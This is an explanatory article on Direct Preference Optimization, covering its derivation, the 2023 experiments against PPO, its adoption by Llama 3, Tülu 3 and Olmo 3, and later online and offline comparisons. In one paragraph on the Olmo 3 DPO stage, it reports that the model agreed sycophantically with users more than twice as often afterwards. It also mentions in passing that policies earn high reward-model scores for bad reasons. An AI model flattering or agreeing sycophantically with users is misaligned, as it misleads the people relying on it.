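# Direct Preference Optimization and the claim that it matches PPO-based RLHF

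## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a large language model to give the kind of response that people prefer. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and it fits the model to those labels with a single supervised loss, much like a classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate scoring network on the same labels and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. They reported that DPO matched or beat RLHF with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

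The mathematical argument behind the experiments is that DPO and RLHF have the same objective, but DPO optimizes it in fewer training stages. The argument starts from the RLHF pipeline as it stood in 2023.

### The RLHF pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, written π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to answer better, and later work followed this method.

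Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people which of the two is better, and train a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Finally, they train the SFT model with PPO to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

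People compare responses, rather than grade them, because grades are noisy. Liu, in *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on a talk by the DPO co-author Archit Sharma, points out that absolute scores drift between raters, prompts and even days, while "which is better?" is an easier question. To get from comparisons back to scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their results. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

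P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). DPO relies on the fact that adding the same number to both rewards leaves this loss unchanged.

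The reward model is only an approximation, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training pairs. A policy trained on its scores alone tends to end up with responses that score highly for bad reasons. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model π_ref, and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and a number β sets how heavily it counts:

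maximise over π: average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the reward cannot be differentiated directly with respect to the model's weights, and RLHF uses reinforcement learning instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The update raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. PPO also clips these updates, so the gradient for a token drops to zero once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction. After one to four gradient steps, the policy generates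 a new batch.

PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because it needs at least four models (policy, reference, reward and value), trains two of them, and must generate text throughout. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a study of PPO's memory use, left out full fine-tuning with PPO "due to its extreme cost". *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also lists complexity, instability and sensitivity to hyperparameters as problems that earlier work had not solved. Rafailov and colleagues trace some of the instability to the value function. Policy gradients vary widely from batch to batch unless one subtracts a suitable baseline from the reward. In their analysis, this baseline depends on a sum over all possible responses, and the value network that estimates it can be hard to train.

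### From the objective to the loss

DPO's derivation begins with the same KL-penalised objective and asks which policy would maximise it if one could choose any distribution over responses. Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, it merges with the reward into one average, that of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

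log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression under it, except that the lower expression does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), repairs that, at the price of a leftover term −log Z(x) that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

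π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.859, and the optimal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. These balance reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their average reward minus the penalty is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for keeping both probabilities at 0.5, which has no penalty, and 0.31 for always giving the better response, which has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69. With β at 0.5, the optimal probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12, and with β at 2, they would be 0.62 and 0.38.

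The closed form was known before DPO, and it is of little direct use, because for a real language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible string of text. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the two-response example, the log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, while log Z is 0.62. Adding log Z to each recovers the original rewards, 1 and 0. Leaving it out shifts both rewards by the same amount, so their difference is still 1.

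The difference is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the intractable term cancels. The probability that a person prefers one response now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimal policy, maximise the likelihood of the labels, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

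−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

DPO uses the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Computing this reward requires only the probabilities that π_θ and π_ref assign to text already in the dataset, so training needs no text generation, value function, or separate reward model.

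DPO training starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy as the reference, and goes through the preference pairs in batches. When the SFT model that produced the pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on only the preferred responses and use it as the reference, so that the reference roughly matches the text in the data. Because the reference model never changes, its probabilities for the whole dataset can be computed in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

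### One training pair

The default β in the 2023 paper was 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response to some prompt a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −38. (These numbers are large and negative because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.) The rejected response is then about seven times as probable as the preferred one under the reference model. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

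Some way into training, the policy gives the two responses −39 and −41.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −40 | −38 |
| Policy log-probability | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a probability of σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60 that a person would choose the preferred response, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) ≈ 0.513.

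The next update follows the gradient of the loss. With r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β · σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The σ factor in front weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. Here that is σ(−0.4) = 0.40, down from 0.5 at the start. If the margin had been −0.4, with the pair in the wrong order, the weight would have been 0.60. At a margin of 4 it would be 0.02, and the pair would have almost no further effect. In *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert labels this weight "how wrong". When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of the loss without it, the language model could degenerate.

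The margin measures movement from the reference model, so the loss can fall without the preferred response becoming more probable than the rejected one. If training had stopped with the policy's log-probabilities at −39.5 for the preferred response and −38.5 for the rejected one, the margin would be 0.1 and the loss would have improved to 0.644, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable. On this basis, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only where the optimal RLHF policy itself ranks the preferred response first. This condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected response too strongly.

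That condition seems stronger than the derivation requires. In the closed form, the RLHF optimum also starts from the reference model's ranking and adds the reward difference divided by β. In the worked pair, the reference model favours the rejected response by 2, so with β at 0.1, RLHF would also rank the rejected response higher for any true reward difference below 0.2. Yang and colleagues accept this and regard it as the correct trade-off for RLHF's objective. Their example is a good reason not to read the DPO loss as a measure of quality, but a weaker reason to think that the two optima differ.

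### The language model as a reward model

The derivation explains the 2023 paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Any policy, compared with a reference model, defines a score for every response, called the implicit reward. DPO trains this score on preference pairs exactly as one trains an ordinary reward model. The language model is already the optimal policy for that score, so no further computation is needed to find it. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the finished DPO model as "simply a byproduct" of training a reward model. Lambert finds that readers often miss this because it is easy to think of DPO as only training a policy. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, the function that computes the loss also returns the implicit rewards.

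Restricting the reward model to this special form does not limit the preferences or optimal policies it can represent, as Rafailov and colleagues show in their Theorem 1. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. In the two-response example, the rewards 1 and 0 are equivalent to 11 and 10, and also to the log-ratios 0.38 and −0.62. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between responses, because the extra amount cancels in every comparison, and they lead to the same optimal policy, because it also cancels in the normalisation. Under Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some model π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. They prove this by taking any reward in the class and subtracting β log Z(x), which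 depends only on the prompt. In the appendix, they also show that each class has only one such member and extend the result from pairs to rankings of several responses.

So restricting the reward to this form loses nothing that preference data could reveal, as long as the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. But the theorem establishes only that "some model π" exists. The derivation of the optimum in the paper's appendix likewise assumes a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can be any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy tabular, as if it stored a separate adjustable probability for every prompt and response. A transformer has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. Where it cannot represent the optimal policy,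 minimising the DPO loss and maximising the RLHF objective can lead to different models.

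## What did the 2023 experiments show, and who adopted the method?

DPO and RLHF can produce different models in practice, so the claim that DPO matches PPO depends on experiments. Rafailov and colleagues ran three, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but only the first two compared DPO with a working PPO model.

### Sentiment control

The first task was to continue a film review so that it came out positive. The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of IMDb reviews, and the model was GPT-2-large, already fine-tuned on such reviews. The task is artificial, but anyone can compute its true reward with an existing sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and used the classifier to label every possible pair, six per prompt and 150,000 in all.

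A policy can often gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so a comparison on reward alone would favour whichever method had the weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted average reward against KL divergence after every 100 training steps. They did 22 runs across all the methods, varying how tightly each one held the policy to the reference model. They ran DPO with four values of β from 0.05 to 5, and PPO with four KL targets from 3 to 12. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

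The researchers also gave PPO the classifier itself as its reward, once in an off-the-shelf implementation and once in their own version, with normalised rewards and further tuning. DPO still performed better. A poor reward model can't explain this, since the classifier's scores are correct by definition here. PPO was trained to maximise the reward plotted in the results, while DPO was trained only on which of two texts scored higher. In principle PPO could have reached any point that DPO reached, so the shortfall must come from its optimisation or its settings. The result is good evidence that DPO optimises the shared objective easily, but weaker evidence about PPO at its best, particularly as later studies found that PPO improves a lot with tuning. The preference labels were also more consistent than human ones, because they all came from one classifier.

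### Summarization

The second task, summarizing Reddit posts, used real human preferences. These came from an earlier project in which people had compared summaries by a different but similarly trained model. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with human-written ones.

DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This was PPO's best setting. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best result also beat best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune DPO's β, although they set it to 0.5 for this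 task instead of their default of 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same two models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, without further training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO's lead was wider than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had trained on unlabeled Reddit prompts that DPO did not use. They call this only initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

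The four-point lead on Reddit posts depends on the prompt given to GPT-4 as judge. Rafailov and colleagues used a simple prompt to ask which summary better covered the important points, and a second prompt that also asked for conciseness. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise one for their main results. To check this choice, they recruited 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. Every comparison was against PPO at temperature 0.

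| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO (temperature 0.25) | SFT (temperature 0.25) | PPO (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to DPO's. Switching to the concise prompt raised DPO's win rate by seven points, more than the gap between 61% and 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, which supports the choice of the concise prompt, but that figure comes from 272 judgments on about 150 pairs of summaries. The margin of error is six or seven points, so the true rate could be barely above one half. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 65% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The two models' summaries seem to have been close in quality.

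The SFT column is another reason for caution, because people preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's in only 57% of 122 judgments. If that figure is about right, PPO had improved only modestly on the model it started from, and DPO was compared with a fairly weak baseline.

### Dialogue

The third task used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant. Each ends in two responses and a label showing which was preferred. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting model's responses with the preferred ones in test conversations that had a single question. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses.

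This experiment used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the original Pythia-2.8B. They considered best-of-128 "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance" because of the summarization results and because both methods optimize the same reward. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better.

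Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, but it takes far too much computation for everyday use because it generates 128 responses to every question. A tie with it suggests that DPO extracts about as much from the preference data as a separate reward model does. But the tie does not show how a well-trained PPO model would have scored. The abstract's statement that DPO "matches or improves response quality" in dialogue is not based on a direct comparison with PPO.

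The human study covered only summaries, so the dialogue results rely entirely on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 misjudged one of the printed examples, which asked "what is 7 plus 2". The preferred response in the dataset was 11, while DPO's model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose 11 as the accurate answer, a mistake that Rafailov and colleagues point out.

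The DPO paper's open questions include whether the method would work on models orders of magnitude larger. Developers who used it provided the first answers.

### From Zephyr to Llama 3

When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, and most open models that people called aligned had only been through SFT. Lambert recalls that it took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. He credits Zephyr-Beta, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with having "opened the floodgates" of research on training open models from preferences. He also credits UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels came from a strong language model instead of people. With DPO and UltraFeedback, developers needed neither a reinforcement learning system nor a team of labellers. Later in 2023, Diffusion-DPO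 adapted the DPO loss to image generators.

Meta's Llama 3 brought DPO to a much larger scale. For the first release, in April 2024, Meta combined DPO with PPO, which Interconnects' *Llama 3* called a "wild alignment workflow". Meta had dropped PPO by July, when it published a model with 405 billion parameters. The introduction to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In Meta's own comparison, DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required length or format.

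This is the most direct support that DPO received from a large developer, and it concerns a model almost 70 times the size of GPT-J. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains no figures for the comparison and no account of how much effort went into PPO. Meta's recipe also differed from the one in the 2023 paper:

- Training ran in six rounds, each with new preference labels. DPO used mainly the latest batches, which came from the best models of earlier rounds, so its pairs stayed close to what the current policy would write.
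- A separate reward model remained. It chose the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses to each prompt, and these became examples for SFT.
- Meta changed the loss to stabilise training. It ignored formatting tokens and added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred response probable.

Llama 3's training used a reward model and fresh samples, though not PPO. Its success is little evidence of how well DPO works on a fixed set of old pairs, which is how Rafailov and colleagues had tested it.

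### One stage among several

Ai2 trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, in three stages: SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a maths problem. RLVR can do without a learned reward model, so it avoids one weakness of RLHF. It works only where answers can be checked, but DPO could still be used for other tasks.

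Ai2 used the same three stages a year later for the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most developers of such models had left out preference training because they saw it as a way to match human tastes. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 included it to make the model more capable. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B, a strong open model, had lowered the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5. Ai2 then built preference pairs with the same responses as the preferred ones and responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 72.9. Nobody labelled the pairs individually, because Ai2 assumed that the larger model's response was better.

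Ai2 also tested the stages separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, and 74.1 after all three. The higher score with all three explains why a developer would keep both DPO and RLVR. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between DPO and RLVR is weak evidence that DPO is better. The comparison also doesn't test the 2023 claim, because the two stages used different data and the reinforcement learning algorithm was not PPO.

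Another reason to use DPO is that it takes less compute. In Ai2's reinforcement learning runs, generating text took about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO doesn't generate text during training, although someone still has to produce the preference pairs beforehand. Liquid AI gives a similar reason in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), calling DPO-type losses a good trade-off between capability and iteration speed. To build pairs for its small LFM2 models, Liquid AI sampled five responses to each prompt from the SFT model, had several language models score them together with existing responses, and paired the best with the worst. It also divided each implicit reward by the length of the response.

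Two other 2025 releases show how varied the recipes had become. *Olmo 3* notes that Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a binary classifier loss in what Lambert describes as a single offline stage on data scored by a reward model.

Developers are still using DPO in 2026. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists DPO, SFT and reinforcement learning as the three key methods of post-training. The developers of Index SLM, a small model, applied DPO to writing, instruction following and safety, with over 100,000 preference pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) explains that DPO suits open-ended writing because it learns from comparisons, and such writing rarely has one best answer to imitate. The developers used the 2023 paper's default settings, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of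 10⁻⁶.

DPO sometimes needs adjustment to work. AMD's Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that DPO on Ai2's preference data at first left the model less accurate than SFT had, although the same recipe caused no such loss in an ordinary model. The developers solved the problem by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the sub-networks. The preference data can also cause problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs judged by a GPT model led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs of large-model and small-model responses.

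### Lambert's assessment

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, offers hypotheses about why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier, although it is simple and many models have used it well. He thinks developers can get a solid model from DPO, but not the best one, and that most large labs have enough engineers to use other methods with higher peak performance. He also thinks DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many different teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. These hypotheses are hard to check from outside because the leading labs publish little about their training.

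Olmo 3 provides a partial test. After the first release of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning stage from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, was 70.7 after DPO, 72.5 after the first round of reinforcement learning and 78.1 after the longer one. The score had not levelled off when Ai2 ran out of compute, whereas Ai2 found that it had to stop DPO early to get good results. This fits Lambert's view for tasks with checkable answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two chat responses is better, the score fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after the first round of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after the longer one, which was no better than after SFT.

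## Do later comparisons find that DPO matches PPO?

In most later comparisons, DPO does not match PPO, at least when it uses a fixed set of preference pairs (offline DPO), as in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. In the two main comparisons of 2024, PPO did slightly better in chat and much better in programming. Later work closed most of the gap by training with DPO on fresh responses from the model itself, but those responses need labels, which usually come from a reward model.

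### Dialogue, safety and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO models led many academic benchmarks while the best-known products, such as ChatGPT, relied on PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogue data from the 2023 paper, this time with a working PPO model for comparison. GPT-4 judged the two models' answers to 100 test questions twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons, tied 28 and lost 30. Human judges gave similar results, with 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses for PPO.

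That lead is modest, since two equally good models would produce a split of 42 to 30 or wider about one time in five. Compared with the preferred responses in the dataset, the two methods were almost level, with 57 wins and 22 losses for PPO and 55 wins and 24 losses for DPO. The gap was clearer on a reward model that neither method had used in training, where SFT scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718.

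The second test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness was measured relative to Beaver, a public model trained on the same dataset. In the main results, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's were much more helpful. However, the DPO model had trained on a filtered version of the data and the PPO model on all of it. The appendix has results for both methods on each version.

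| Training pairs | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

PPO was clearly better on the first two versions and worse on the last, where the reward model could learn only about safety and the PPO model often refused to answer. PPO's lead on this task therefore depends on the data, although PPO gained much more from the complete set. DPO also needed a better starting model. It reached 71.8% when that model had extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses, but only 55.4% without it.

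The widest gaps were in competitive programming. On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them to hidden tests. On APPS, a problem counted as solved if one of five programs passed. These are the results for Code Llama 34B:

| Method | CodeContests | APPS, introductory problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 38.6% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% | not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% |
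| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% |

PPO scored 22.4%, beating the 16.4% of AlphaCode, DeepMind's specialised 41-billion-parameter system. DPO scored zero because training had broken the model, which was producing meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data. That is a real risk of the method, but the zero does not measure how far a working DPO model would trail PPO.

The code tasks also go beyond the 2023 claim, which was about learning from preferences. PPO used no learned reward model here. It received 10 points for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other, while offline DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. Better feedback can't fully explain PPO's advantage, because on APPS the same tests labelled the pairs for iterative DPO, which still scored below SFT. But Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem for those pairs. Where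 all five failed, they took a correct solution from the dataset, so some of the training text didn't come from the model. PPO's advantage also grew with model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than SFT's 30.0%.

### Three settings for PPO

PPO did not start out ahead on code. In its first version, it solved fewer than half as many introductory APPS problems as the SFT model it had started from. Xu and colleagues then changed three settings, one after another:

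| Version | APPS, introductory | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 0.718 |

An advantage measures how much better or worse a choice did than the value function predicted. Normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, which steadies the updates. Larger batches average out more of the noise; the default in the other experiments was 512. The last change makes the reference model a running average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it ends up from the SFT model. This helps on hard tasks, but PPO no longer optimises quite the same objective as DPO with a fixed reference.

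A comparison with badly configured PPO can therefore be worthless, and the 2023 experiments may have had this problem. However, the three settings barely mattered for dialogue, where even the first version of PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. The 2023 experiments tested PPO on sentiment control and summarization, which are closer to dialogue than to competitive programming, so if PPO was undertrained there, the cause may have been something other than these settings.

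### The same model and the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at Ai2 and the University of Washington, ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Both methods started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and used the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 per dataset. PPO's reward model was trained on those pairs, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset. Before preference training, Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

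| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to work through a maths problem in steps, which may explain their better reasoning scores. PPO also averaged 2.3 points higher in safety, almost entirely because of the Chatbot Arena dataset, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Their safety scores were about equal on the other four datasets.

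The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. That 9.5-point difference is more than 13 times PPO's average lead over DPO.

PPO also has a separate reward model that can be improved. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the UltraFeedback average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because maths results improved. On the newer Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. Adding unlabelled maths and coding prompts to the last setup lowered the average to 58.9, below SFT. PPO's best results were higher than DPO's in these experiments, but PPO also had more components that could fail.

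### Training on fresh responses

Unlike offline DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model and learns from text that the current policy has just written. Researchers can test how much the second difference matters by training with DPO on such text. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses between rounds of training, a reward model or another judge labels them, and training continues on the new pairs.

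*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that iterative DPO beat offline DPO on reward and in GPT-4's judgement. In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing more than half of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. GPT-4 still preferred PPO, which had 36 wins, 36 ties and 28 losses against iterative DPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found a clear advantage for online training and looked for the cause. Ivison and colleagues describe its experiments as using IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss. Neither limited coverage nor poor response quality in the offline data convincingly explained the gap on its own. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good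 responses.

By 2025, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which had become popular for training reasoning models, had replaced PPO as the usual online method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It uses this average in place of PPO's value function, so it has one fewer network to train.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, compares GRPO with several versions of DPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and the versions of DPO differed in how often that copy received the latest weights. It never received them in offline DPO, received them every 5, 10 or 100 training steps in semi-online DPO, and received them after every step in online DPO. A program checked the answers to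 maths problems, and a public reward model scored the answers to ordinary chat requests.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's improvement on either test. This comparison tests the effect of fresh responses more strictly than most, because the offline pairs also came from the starting model and were labelled by the same verifier or reward model. They lacked only responses written after training began. Semi-online DPO shows that the responses need not be brand new. When the model generating them was updated only every 100 steps, it scored 58.9 in maths, the highest score, though within the margin of error of online DPO. On chat requests, the same interval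 made training unstable.

The ranking of online DPO and GRPO is less certain. The AlpacaEval figures above come from an older GPT-4 judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0 on AlpacaEval, while GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. Offline DPO scored well below both in every case. The DPO loss can evidently perform about as well as a modern reinforcement learning algorithm when both train on samples from the current model, although GRPO's score is not direct evidence of how PPO would perform.

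Online DPO is less simple than the 2023 method. People cannot label new pairs after every training step, so a reward model must do it, or a verifier where answers can be checked. The model must also generate text throughout training. Of the requirements that Rafailov and colleagues removed, only the value function is still unnecessary, and GRPO does not need one either. Online DPO does save memory, because each update uses two responses instead of a whole group as in GRPO, and the semi-online version can generate many batches in parallel while training continues.

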